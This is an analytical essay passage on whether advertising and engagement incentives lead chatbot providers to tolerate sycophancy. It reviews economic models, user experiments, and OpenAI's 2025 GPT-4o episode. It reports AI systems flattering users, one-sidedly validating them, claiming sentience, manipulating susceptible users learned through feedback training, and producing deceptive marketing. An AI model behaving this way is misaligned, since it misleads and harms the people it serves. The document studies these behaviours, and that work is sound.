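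A provider without ads may thus have some reason to tolerate drift among free users. Limits on free messages strengthen that reason, because a user who keeps reaching the limit has an incentive to upgrade. Ads can also change who subscribes. In four experiments with 1,063 participants, Rosendo-Rios and Shukla found that adding a single ad-supported plan attracted free users but also tempted paying subscribers to downgrade. Offering two ad-supported plans tempted fewer subscribers. A provider that gains ad revenue this way may lose subscription fees, so the growth of ads doesn't simply add a new incentive to the existing ones.

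*Metered access* rewards extra use more directly than ads do. If a provider charges 0.4 cents for a message that costs 0.2 cents to serve, it makes 0.2 cents on every extra message. On the same assumptions, ChatGPT's ads have never earned that much above cost per message. Long-winded answers would therefore seem to suit a metered provider very well.

A business that pays for metered access sees extra use on its bill. If its costs rise by 3% with no better results, it can complain, instruct the model to give shorter answers, or switch to another model. Padding takes up free users' time and attention, but they get no bill that adds this up. The bill protects against padding only if the paying customer wants shorter or more honest conversations. A company that buys metered access to build a companion app may want its users to chat for hours, and the model provider earns more the longer they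 chat.

The hardest case is a provider that serves everyone with one model. Retraining usually changes the model for free users, subscribers and businesses at once, so the provider has to add up the gains and losses across all of them. Suppose it has 50 million subscribers and sells 10 million enterprise seats at $30 a month each. Each month of drift earns it an extra $41 million from subscribers but also loses it 1% of its enterprise seats, which would have brought in $60 million over the 20 months they would otherwise have lasted.

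This provider is better off correcting the drift if ads on the free version only cover the cost of serving it, and free users then benefit from what business customers demand. But if the free version has 2 billion users who each add 28 cents, the provider is better off leaving the drift in place, and business customers get a worse model because of ads shown only to free users. The figures are invented, but a growing ad business could change a provider's decision in this way even if the drift stayed the same.

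Providers can partly avoid this trade-off by giving different customers different system prompts or models. A provider could correct the drift for businesses first and for free users later. If drift lasted longer on a company's plans with ads than on its plans without them, that would be much better evidence about incentives than a comparison between companies, which differ in many other ways.

### When more use means less benefit

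Economists have modeled many of these incentives, but none of the models covers sycophancy. Some include something close to engagement drift, because a platform can increase use in ways that leave people worse off. Others assume that people use a service more only when it serves them better. These are a useful starting point because they show what advertising does without drift.

Anderson and Coate (2005), in *Market Provision of Broadcasting*, model two free television channels that sell ads. Each viewer watches one program or none and benefits more from a program closer to their taste. Each ad reduces that benefit by a fixed amount. Advertisers pay according to the number of viewers. The channels may show more ads than is best for society, since ads annoy viewers, or fewer, since ads help companies reach customers. Letting channels charge viewers can leave society worse off.

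In this model, a channel can attract more viewers only by pleasing them, with fewer ads or a program they like better. Advertising therefore puts a provider's interests in conflict with its users' only if use can increase without users benefiting more, as happens with engagement drift.

*Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) models platforms that choose how addictive to be. A more addictive platform is worse to join, but each extra minute on it is more tempting once someone has joined. Users decide which platforms to join and then how to divide their time among them. An advertising-funded platform earns more the longer they stay.

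One of their numerical examples has a single platform and a user with plenty of time. If the platform isn't addictive, the user spends 0.69 units of time on it and gains 0.15 units of benefit. But the platform's best strategy is to raise its addictiveness until the user is barely willing to join. The user then spends 1.0 units, about 44% more, and gains nothing. This closely resembles engagement drift, since use rises while the benefit disappears.

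Ichihashi and Kim then let the platforms charge a fixed price and earn nothing from time spent. Every platform chooses zero addictiveness because it can charge more for a better service. This result is the clearest theoretical support for the view that subscriptions discourage drift, but it depends on assumptions that chatbots may not meet.

In Ichihashi and Kim's model, people know how addictive a platform is before they join. A chatbot can drift after someone has subscribed, and the subscriber may mistake flattery for good advice. They would then pay more for the drifted version, and the provider would have no reason to correct the drift. People in the model also pay only once, when they join. Ichihashi and Kim suggest that a person's far-sighted self can be thought of as choosing whether to join, and a short-sighted self as choosing how much time to spend. A monthly subscription comes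 up for renewal after the habit has formed, when the short-sighted self may have more say.

They also leave out serving cost, which at ChatGPT's 2026 ad rates could remove most of the incentive to lengthen chats.

A fixed price doesn't always leave people better off, either. Ichihashi and Kim find that people who divide a fixed amount of time between two or more platforms do better with free, addictive platforms than with paid ones that aren't addictive. They avoid the fee, and each free platform has to offer enough to stop them from spending all their time on its rivals. This result gives some support to OpenAI's argument for free access, but it depends on users knowing what they are getting.

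In the model, the effect of competition depends on how scarce people's time is. If people have time to spare, competing platforms become less addictive to attract them, but if time is scarce, each platform becomes more addictive to take time from the others. When making a service addictive also costs money, the platforms can all become so addictive that they would earn more under a shared limit. Chatbot providers competing for the same evening hours could face a similar problem, with each reluctant to correct drift alone.

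*A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski, 2024) similarly finds that an advertising-funded social media platform can profit from content that harms users if the content makes them spend more time there. A subscription removes this incentive, because harmful content reduces what people will pay for the platform.

This result excludes network effects, which arise when one person's activity makes a service more valuable to others. In an online appendix, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues add them and find that a subscription platform may show harmful content too, but only if the content makes people more active overall and the platform has many subscribers who are not very sensitive to price. Most chatbot conversations are private, so the version without network effects probably fits chatbots better. But its result, like that of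 the model of addictive platforms, holds only if subscribers value a worse product less.

The appendix also covers a platform that publicly removes some harmful posts while quietly leaving others in people's feeds. An advertising-funded platform may profit from doing both if users like to see rule-breakers punished. A chatbot provider could likewise withdraw an update that is being mocked online but keep milder flattery that nobody has complained about. A quick response to a public scandal is therefore weak evidence that a provider corrects drift in general.

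### Models of ads, prices and plans

Advertising can harm people without any engagement drift. *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025) models a platform where everyone who joins spends the same fixed amount of time, and the platform decides how much of that time goes to ads. Some users don't realize how often a targeted ad makes a product look right for them when it isn't. If the platform must choose between ads and a fee, and these users are naive enough, it fills its service with ads aimed at them, and more sophisticated users stay away. Those who stay away also lose, because the advertiser raises its price for everyone.

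In this model, the advertiser profits only from naive users. Sophisticated users learn from the ads but don't buy more on average, so reaching them is worth nothing to the advertiser. Competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem, because naive users overvalue the ads and accept too many of them.

Acemoglu and colleagues don't consider whether a chatbot's manner could make people more trusting. If flattery made users less critical of the ads beneath an answer, drift could raise ad revenue even if users sent no more messages. This is conjecture. Chatbots also resemble both entertainment platforms and search engines, where people come with a question, and Acemoglu and colleagues caution that their model suits entertainment platforms better.

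*Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) applies similar reasoning to chatbots and finds a reason for advertising-funded providers to care about quality. In its model, a single provider offers several plans and chooses the answer quality, amount of advertising and price of each. Ads make answers less useful, for example because people trust the answers less or withhold personal details. But better answers also make the ads more valuable, since a chatbot that understands what a shopper needs can help match the shopper with a suitable product.

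Under these assumptions, ads can fund useful service for people who would otherwise get none. Subscribers who avoid ads can end up worse off, because the provider makes the middle plans less attractive and can then charge more for the best one. A moderate limit on advertising can be better for users than no limit or a ban. Cheaper computing leads the provider to improve its answers and show fewer ads on some plans, but its total ad revenue can still rise. In the formula for drift, cheaper computing lowers c, so it also makes extra messages more profitable at any ad rate.

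Ji and colleagues do not include drift or time spent. If flattery makes a chatbot worse at understanding what people need, their argument counts against tolerating drift, because correcting the drift would raise the value of ads. But a chatbot could match people with the right running shoes and still praise their bad business plans.

*Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* (2026) finds, less encouragingly, that a platform invests less in quality when ads become more profitable across the board. Higher ad profits lead the platform to give more people access to its content. Providing better content then costs the platform more, because it has to leave more of the benefit to the users who value that content most to keep them from switching to a cheaper option. The two models give different answers on whether advertising rewards better service, and neither establishes whether advertising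 rewards honesty.

The need to keep users can also limit how many ads a provider shows. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) models a provider that decides whether to show an ad with each answer to a free user. Every answer costs money to serve. An ad brings in revenue at once, but repeated ads make the user more likely to leave. An answer without an ad gives the user a good experience, which makes them more likely to return and eventually subscribe. The provider should show the ad only if the immediate revenue is worth more than the future revenue the ad puts at risk.

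In a simulation of 500 users over 20 periods, Zhang and colleagues found that constant ads brought in money early but drove away users and subscribers later. Stronger competition also favored fewer ads, because users could leave more easily. A provider that looks far enough ahead therefore has good reason to limit its advertising.

The same argument gives the provider no reason to restrain flattery. In Zhang and colleagues' model, every ad-free answer a person uses adds to their good experience, whether or not the answer was sound. The provider can't choose how honest to be. If it could, and if flattery brought people back, a provider that valued retention would show fewer ads and flatter more.

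## Whether agreeable chatbots keep their users

If flattery doesn't bring people back, a provider can correct it without losing usage. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 partly support the premise that agreeableness increases use. People tend to prefer a chatbot that takes their side when they discuss a quarrel or another personal problem, but those who want help with a practical decision don't seem to want more agreement than chatbots already give them.

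### How people rate a chatbot that takes their side

The best-known evidence for the premise is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a past conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some got a version that endorsed what they had done, and others got one that disapproved.

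People who had talked to the endorsing version said they were more likely to use the chatbot again for similar questions. The difference was 0.61 points on a seven-point scale, or 13%. They also rated its answers 9% higher and trusted it more. In the other two experiments, where people imagined themselves in a stranger's conflict and read a single reply, the difference in their wish to return was larger, at 0.83 and 0.96 points.

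The same people got worse advice by most standards. After the live chat, those who had used the endorsing version felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. In the imagined conflicts, Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong, and participants wrote a message to the other party. Half apologized or admitted fault after a sycophantic reply, compared with three quarters after a critical one. Engagement drift would look like this, with users more eager to return but without a matching gain.

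But the comparison exaggerates what a provider would lose by correcting drift. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, one version was instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The 13% gap therefore reflects both the appeal of support and the unpleasantness of being condemned, and no provider would correct flattery by condemning every user. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. Their sycophantic version endorsed users about as often as commercial chatbots did, so the experiment does show that ordinary chatbots are more appealing than harsh ones.

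A similar limit applies to *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 3,285 people discussed gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare with chatbots. They consistently preferred and chose to interact with sycophantic chatbots over ones that challenged their beliefs. The sycophantic chatbots also made their views more extreme. However, Iyer (2025) notes in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that GPT-4o without special instructions did not make views significantly more extreme, so the sycophantic version may have been more one-sided than the product people used.

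The third of these experiments separated two ingredients of sycophancy. Hedrih (2026) describes it in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. Some of the 1,183 participants got chatbots that supplied facts about the topic, while others got chatbots that only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts accounted for most of the effect on people's views, but validation accounted for their enjoyment. This suggests that if a provider restored the missing counterarguments and kept the sympathetic tone, people might enjoy the chatbot about as much as before.

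### When the alternative is neutral

A better test of correction compares a supportive chatbot with a neutral one. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in several experiments on personal advice, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Because GPT-4o tends to validate people by default, they added a second step to remove any validating language from the neutral chatbot's answers.

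In one experiment, 500 people described a personal situation and talked briefly with three unlabeled versions of a chatbot. One supported their view, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most want to continue with, 54.6% chose the supportive version, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

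The result supports the premise, but a provider wouldn't necessarily lose 54.6% of its users by making its chatbot neutral. Someone who likes one version best may still be willing to use another, especially if they never compare the two. And 45.4% of the participants preferred a version that didn't take their side.

Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks, which gives some idea of whether flattery loses its appeal. People in the chatbot groups had 12 conversations about topics like ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The supportive version made people feel more understood than the neutral one from the start, and this difference grew over time, although the chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations. People also found the supportive version more helpful and felt better after talking to it, but these ratings stayed flat or declined slightly.

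By the end of the study, people who used the supportive chatbot were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than among people who used the neutral version. Users of the supportive version were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of seven, compared with 5.70), though they spent no less time with other people. Their emotional well-being was no better than that of the neutral group.

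About 16% of participants assigned to a chatbot did not complete all the sessions, with no significant difference between the supportive, neutral and challenging versions. The experiment could still have missed an effect of flattery on retention. Participants earned a $10 bonus for finishing, and with about 340 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about eight percentage points or more. In the worked example of a $20 subscription, a change of 0.2 points in monthly churn was enough to make drift profitable.

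### More agreement than people want

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the main evidence against the premise. In this experiment, about 1,500 American adults each faced ten of 30 kinds of decisions, such as how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger or what a company would earn. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided without a chatbot, after talking to an ordinary one, or after talking to a more sycophantic one.

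The ordinary chatbot had a system prompt designed to make it resemble ChatGPT. The more sycophantic version had the same prompt plus one instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. Both ran on either GPT-4o or the newer GPT-5.2, chosen at random.

To measure sycophancy, Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 arguments for and against the choices users faced, and had another language model record which ones came up in each conversation. In one task, users decided how many dull counting jobs to do for pay. The hourly wage is an argument for doing more, and boredom is one for doing fewer. An impartial chatbot would mention each argument equally often whichever way the user was leaning.

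The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that didn't, and the more sycophantic version was 59 points more likely. Measured as a share of all arguments raised, those on the user's side rose from 62% to 77%. The language model also rated how much each chatbot agreed with people and flattered them, and its ratings matched those of human assistants fairly well.

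After each conversation, participants rated how useful and enjoyable it was and said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later conversation. They knew this choice would take effect for a randomly chosen 1% of them, which gave them some reason to answer honestly.

| Measure | Average | Effect of extra sycophancy | Effect of GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, from 1 to 5 | 3.52 | −0.07 | +0.18 |
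| Enjoyment, from 1 to 5 | 3.51 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Wanted the same chatbot again | 65% | −1.5 points | +5.6 points |

Extra sycophancy made the chatbot slightly less attractive on all three measures. The fall in demand for reuse was not statistically significant, but the range of plausible values runs from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 0.1, so a meaningful gain is very unlikely. A better model raised demand for reuse by nearly four times the size of that fall. For this kind of decision, a provider that wants people to return should improve its model rather than make it more agreeable.

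People had good reason to prefer the ordinary version. It made them more accurate on tasks with a correct answer, and it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together because it still raised points they had overlooked. The more sycophantic version did not bring them closer together. People still felt more certain of their decisions after talking to it, even though they apparently noticed that it was somewhat less useful.

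Conlon and Schwardmann also examined whether companies are making chatbots more sycophantic. They sent 60 standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Every model favored the user's side. About 65% were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and all were less sycophantic than the version with the extra instruction. The first few models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but sycophancy did not increase significantly from 2024 onward.

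This is evidence against the idea that competition keeps pushing chatbots toward more flattery. It is weaker evidence about drift within a product, because the test used the same system prompt for every model and scored only the first reply. The test would therefore miss a change to a provider's own instructions or the effect of memory after months of conversation. It also can't show how advertising affects sycophancy, because ChatGPT had carried ads for only a month when the experiment took place in March 2026.

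### The preferred level of agreeableness

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that chatbots may already be close to users' "bliss point", the level of validation people like best. Less validation would make a chatbot seem cold, and more would make it seem insincere or useless. This can reconcile most of the experiments' results, because they compared different parts of the range of validation.

| Experiments | Subject | Less agreeable version | More agreeable version | Preferred version |
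|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Personal conflicts | Condemns the user's actions | Endorses them about as often as commercial chatbots | More agreeable |
| Rathje and colleagues | Politics | Challenges the user's beliefs | Validates them | More agreeable |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Personal advice | Neutral, with validation removed | Supports the user's view | More agreeable |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Mostly economic decisions | Ordinary chatbot | Ordinary chatbot told to build confidence | Less agreeable, by a little |

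The topics also differ, which could explain the results equally well. Praise doesn't help someone trying to win money by forecasting a company's earnings, but a person who has just argued with a friend may want comfort more than a correct verdict. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people were more eager to use the chatbot for complex tasks and tasks with a correct answer, and less eager to use it for moral ones. Conlon and Schwardmann caution that sycophancy may have stronger effects on decisions that involve people's identity or self-image.

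If users prefer a certain level of agreeableness, they will use a chatbot more as it drifts up to that level, even if its advice gets worse. They will use it less if it drifts past that level, so any provider has a reason to correct the excess. A provider that cared only about retention would therefore stop its chatbot from becoming absurdly flattering, but would leave it more agreeable than is good for people.

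If users have a preferred level of agreeableness, small corrections also reduce use very little. Suppose the loss of use grows with the square of the distance from that level, as it roughly does near the top of any smooth curve. To take invented numbers, if a cut of 10 points from the preferred level reduces use by 1%, a cut of 5 points reduces it by only 0.25%, but a cut of 20 points reduces it by 4%. A mild correction may therefore have little effect on use even when a thorough one has a noticeable effect, so a provider might be willing to correct drift in part but not in full.

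None of the four groups compared an ordinary chatbot with a slightly less agreeable one, which is the choice a provider would face. The closest test was at the mental-health chatbot Ash, where the "Honest over agreeable" version raised next-day retention. Ash may have been more agreeable than its users preferred at the time, or the new version may have been better in other ways.

People also differ in how much agreement they like. Noshin and colleagues found many Reddit users who were irritated by praise at the start of ChatGPT's answers, because it wasted their time and made the answers less credible. One person who relied on ChatGPT for a startup deliberately proposed bad ideas, and it supported all of them. Others gave the same prompt to Claude or Gemini and got criticism that ChatGPT had left out. Users who run such checks can leave for a competitor. But people who post about flattery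 on Reddit have already noticed it, and they may not be typical of chatbot users.

People notice praise more easily than one-sided agreement. Participants in experiments by Rathje and colleagues considered sycophantic chatbots unbiased and disagreeable ones highly biased, and those in experiments by Cheng and colleagues often called the sycophantic chatbot objective or honest. Conlon and Schwardmann describe an experiment by Sun and Wang in which agreement without flattery increased trust. Noshin and colleagues report from the same work that sycophancy reduced trust when the chatbot was also very friendly. A chatbot with the level of sycophancy users prefer may therefore avoid gushing compliments but still give sober-sounding answers that leave out the other side.

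### Whether people actually come back

Most of the evidence so far concerns what people said they wanted. It takes no effort for people to say they would use a chatbot again, but returning takes time they could spend on something else. Some studies have measured whether users return, but they tend not to isolate the effect of agreeableness.

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) reports retention tests on Chai, an app for chatting with fictional characters and other companions. Irvine and colleagues trained a scoring model on signals from users' behavior, such as whether a conversation continued, and had the chatbot generate several replies and send the highest-scoring one. In A/B tests with groups of 10,000 new users, this made conversations up to 70% longer and increased retention by more than 30%.

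The increase is far larger than the 3% rise in messages assumed in the worked example, and it came from real users who were free to leave. It shows that a provider can raise retention substantially by choosing replies for engagement. But Irvine and colleagues didn't establish that the replies became more flattering. Their chatbot used a small model that was weak even by the standards of 2023, so many of its replies were probably dull or confused. Removing those would keep people on the app and also serve them better. Modern chatbots have less room for this kind of improvement.

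El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied how competing for an audience affects models' honesty. They trained models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that simulated audiences would prefer. On social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. A 6.3% gain in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. These results suggest that a provider could make its chatbot much less honest for a small commercial benefit. But the audiences were language models, and they judged single messages rather than deciding whether to return to a chatbot.

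Companies have better data than outside researchers. OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update that it later withdrew looked favorable, and an experiment with companion apps found that manipulative replies to a goodbye kept people chatting. These tests measure what people do over minutes or days. A flattering chatbot could pass them and still lose users months later, after its advice has led them to lose money or a friend. It could also retain users better over months than over days, if people grow attached to it.

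*How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarizes a four-week trial in which Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot conversations. The assigned conditions had no significant effect, but people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and more likely to use it in problematic ways. Heavy use could have made them lonelier, or lonely people could have sought more conversation. Four weeks is also a short time, so the trial gives only a hint of how attachment and use go together.

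### The users who come back most

An average can hide a small group of users who respond far more strongly to flattery than everyone else. Suppose a more agreeable update leads 2% of users to send twice as many messages, while the rest find it slightly annoying and send 1% fewer. If both groups sent the same number of messages per person before the update, total messages rise by about 1%. An A/B test would then show a gain, although 98% of users sent fewer messages.

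Training can produce this pattern without anyone planning it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams et al., 2024) describes models trained on approval from simulated users. When only 2% of these users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to recognize and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else, so a test on typical users can miss the problem. Real feedback is noisier, and providers now train against such behavior and test for it.

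*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record of what happens to real people in such cases. It examines 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them psychologically, by their own account or their families'. All the logs contained signs of delusional thinking. One person believed that AI was sentient and professed love for the chatbot, and another tried to found a church.

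Moore and colleagues used a language model to label the messages and checked a sample by hand. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages contained signs of sycophancy, and in 21.2% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Conversations tended to continue for much longer after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest or friendship. This is consistent with flattery and affection keeping vulnerable people talking, but people already absorbed in a conversation may also have been more likely to express affection.

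Moore and colleagues looked for people who had been harmed and used no comparison group, so their logs can't be used to determine how common such cases are or whether sycophancy caused them. Ordinary conversations might contain many of the same signs. Other evidence suggests that susceptibility to sycophancy extends beyond a vulnerable few. Ibrahim and colleagues found no stronger effects among people with fewer social ties or more prior trust in AI, and Cheng and colleagues found that personal traits did not significantly change how much sycophancy raised people's wish to return. Sycophancy may therefore influence most people a little and become dangerous for the few who use the chatbot very heavily.

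The logs average about 20,600 messages per person. If half of those were the person's own, each person sent about as many messages as the average ChatGPT user of mid-2025 would send in eight years. Answering them would cost about $20 per person at the assumed serving cost of 0.2 cents per message.

Such a person's value to a provider depends on how the provider is paid. At ChatGPT's ad rate after Cyber Monday, their messages would bring in about $20 and roughly cover the cost of serving them. In the scenario with $100 billion in annual ad revenue, the messages would bring in about $400, or somewhat less if advertisers paid less for the later messages in a long conversation. A subscription provider would earn nothing from the extra messages, but someone this attached to a chatbot is unlikely to cancel.

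A provider could protect these users without making its chatbot less agreeable for everyone. For example, the chatbot could interrupt very long conversations or refuse to claim sentience. Total use would fall only slightly if these users are rare. It would fall further if the safeguards also affected the many people who use a chatbot heavily without coming to harm.

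## Engagement pressure at companies that did not yet sell ads, or never did

ChatGPT became too flattering in early 2025, and OpenAI took months to correct it, although the company sold no ads until February 2026. Some companion apps without ads also pressure people to stay when they say goodbye. If companies tolerate engagement drift without advertising, ads may contribute little to it.

Engagement pressure at companies that did not sell ads shows that ads are not its only cause. It is weaker evidence against the claim that ads add to the pressure, because OpenAI was seeking users partly for the revenue they might bring later.

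### Training ChatGPT on what users prefer

OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on users' preferences for about a year before the chatbot's flattery became a scandal. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, connects the flattery to this training. Low's *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (2025) reproduces the article at greater length. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed users two answers to the same message, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o to write the kind they chose. Employees called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization".

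The early versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI trained most heavily this way did little better on its internal tests of science and reasoning. But when the company entered one anonymously on LM Arena, the public site formerly called Chatbot Arena, people loved it. A person who worked on the model told the Journal that the method brought a "wow" bump in daily users. Some employees warned that relying too much on users' preferences could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using those preferences in later updates.

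Unlike most of the experiments on agreeableness, the increase in daily users reflects what people did, but the report of it comes from an anonymous source who gave no figure. GPT-4o could also handle speech and images, so people may have come back for reasons other than its manner.

### The April 2025 update

In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how the company responded. The reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for The New York Times, some with OpenAI's approval and others anonymously.

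While working on an update to GPT-4o, OpenAI's engineers made many versions, chose the few that scored best for intelligence and safety, and A/B tested them on some of ChatGPT's users. People preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. But the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going, and it validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI still released HH to everyone on April 25.

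Users complained right away. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH, and by Tuesday it had restored the previous version.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, OpenAI attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Three days later, it explained more fully that it had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and to how the model used recent data. OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

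Employees told reporters more than OpenAI published, and some of what they said is hard to square with the company's account.

| Subject | What OpenAI published | What employees told The New York Times |
|---|---|---|
| A/B tests | Users who tried the update seemed to like it | They were also more likely to return daily |
| Testers' doubts | Some testers felt the model was "slightly off", but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing | The Model Behavior team created a channel on Slack, a messaging service, to discuss sycophancy |
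| The restored version | It gave more balanced responses | It was sycophantic too |

The two accounts differ on the testers' doubts, which matters for judging whether OpenAI knew about the drift before release. Both could be true if the Slack discussion was separate from the formal testing. Even by its own account, OpenAI put good test results ahead of its testers' doubts, and it later called this the wrong decision.

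OpenAI also had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its own guidelines required the model to avoid it. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, so OpenAI could have detected the problem before the release.

### The flattery that remained

OpenAI withdrew HH within days, but it left milder flattery in place for months. The version of GPT-4o it restored, GG, dated from late March. Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries these included GG. OpenAI didn't restore an earlier version because that would have meant losing GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. GG again became the default for hundreds of millions of people, and GPT-4o remained the default until August.

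The delay resembles tolerated drift, but engagement may not have been the main reason for it. A provider that did not care how often people came back might also have kept a model that was better at mathematics. OpenAI was still building its sycophancy tests, and making the chatbot safer for vulnerable people took time. The episode shows that drift can persist because it comes in the same model as real improvements.

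The harm in this period may have been serious. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. OpenAI says it is still unclear how far chatbots cause such crises and how many of these people would have become ill anyway.

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable", and tried to retire GPT-4o. Many users found the new model cold. OpenAI quickly restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, according to *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by To Vima. OpenAI (2026) explained that some Plus and Pro subscribers had wanted more time to move their creative work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

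The correction therefore reached free users first, while subscribers could go back to the more flattering model. This would make sense if OpenAI feared cancellations, since a subscriber who stays is worth far more than a free user. But cost could also explain it, because keeping an old model running is expensive and companies often reserve a choice of models for people who pay.

Subscribers also knowingly chose GPT-4o from a menu, which makes it a milder case than drift that users don't know about. Altman said in October 2025 that some users loved the model and that it was harming others. A company can respect the choice of users who love a model and still be slow to protect those it harms.

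### Code orange and code red

By October 2025, OpenAI's managers saw the less agreeable model as a problem for growth. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". Four employees with access to the message told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he also said the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

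According to Low, OpenAI had declared an earlier code orange in the spring to deal with the sycophancy crisis by making ChatGPT less flattering. Within about six months, it declared another to make ChatGPT grow.

OpenAI could meet a target for daily users without flattery, through faster answers, new features or more sign-ups. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company watches whether people return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. But Turley's message supports the premise that correcting drift can reduce use of a provider's chatbot, or at least shows that the head of the product believed it. He was worried about competitors, and ChatGPT had no ad revenue for him to protect.

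In early December Altman went further and declared a "code red". He told employees to pause side projects for eight weeks and improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", according to Schechner and colleagues. He also wanted the company's models to top LM Arena and ChatGPT to become more personalized through its memory.

Altman was asking for more use of user feedback, which had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, so his order was riskier than a plan to improve speed. But he was not asking OpenAI to bring back the flattery of April, and by then the company had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from becoming too influential. It said it balanced this feedback with expert review and safety tests.

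The same order put OpenAI's work on ads on hold, so quick ad revenue was probably not Altman's main reason for wanting more use.

### The end of GPT-4o

OpenAI announced on January 29, 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It explained that newer models offered a better personality and more control over tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. People who knew about the decision told the Wall Street Journal that another reason was OpenAI's difficulty containing the model's potential for harm. A California judge had recently consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides, mental breakdowns and other harm among ChatGPT users.

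More than 20,000 people signed petitions, some of which opposed GPT-4o's retirement. One man credited the model with talking him out of suicide and helping him repair his relationship with his parents. Others complained that GPT-5.2's safeguards discouraged the kind of close relationships they had formed with GPT-4o.

Retiring GPT-4o cost OpenAI little by this point. Fortune (2026) estimated that 0.1% of users was about 100,000 people, while To Vima put it at possibly hundreds of thousands. The model was available only on plans that cost at least $20 a month. If 300,000 people used it and all of them had canceled a $20 plan, OpenAI would have lost $6 million a month, which is very little for a company its size.

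In August, when far more people were attached to the model, OpenAI had reversed a decision to remove it. This fits a company that corrects drift once fewer users would object, but it also fits OpenAI's own explanation that people needed time to adjust. The model disappeared from ordinary chats four days after ads began. Advertising can't explain why it lasted that long, because for the previous six months it had been available only on plans that OpenAI kept free of ads.

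### Whether OpenAI already had ads in view

The prospect of ad revenue can give a company a financial reason to keep users before it shows any ads. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads Altman once called dystopian* reports that OpenAI was exploring ads to earn money from free users, and that it might personalize the ads with ChatGPT's memory of those users.

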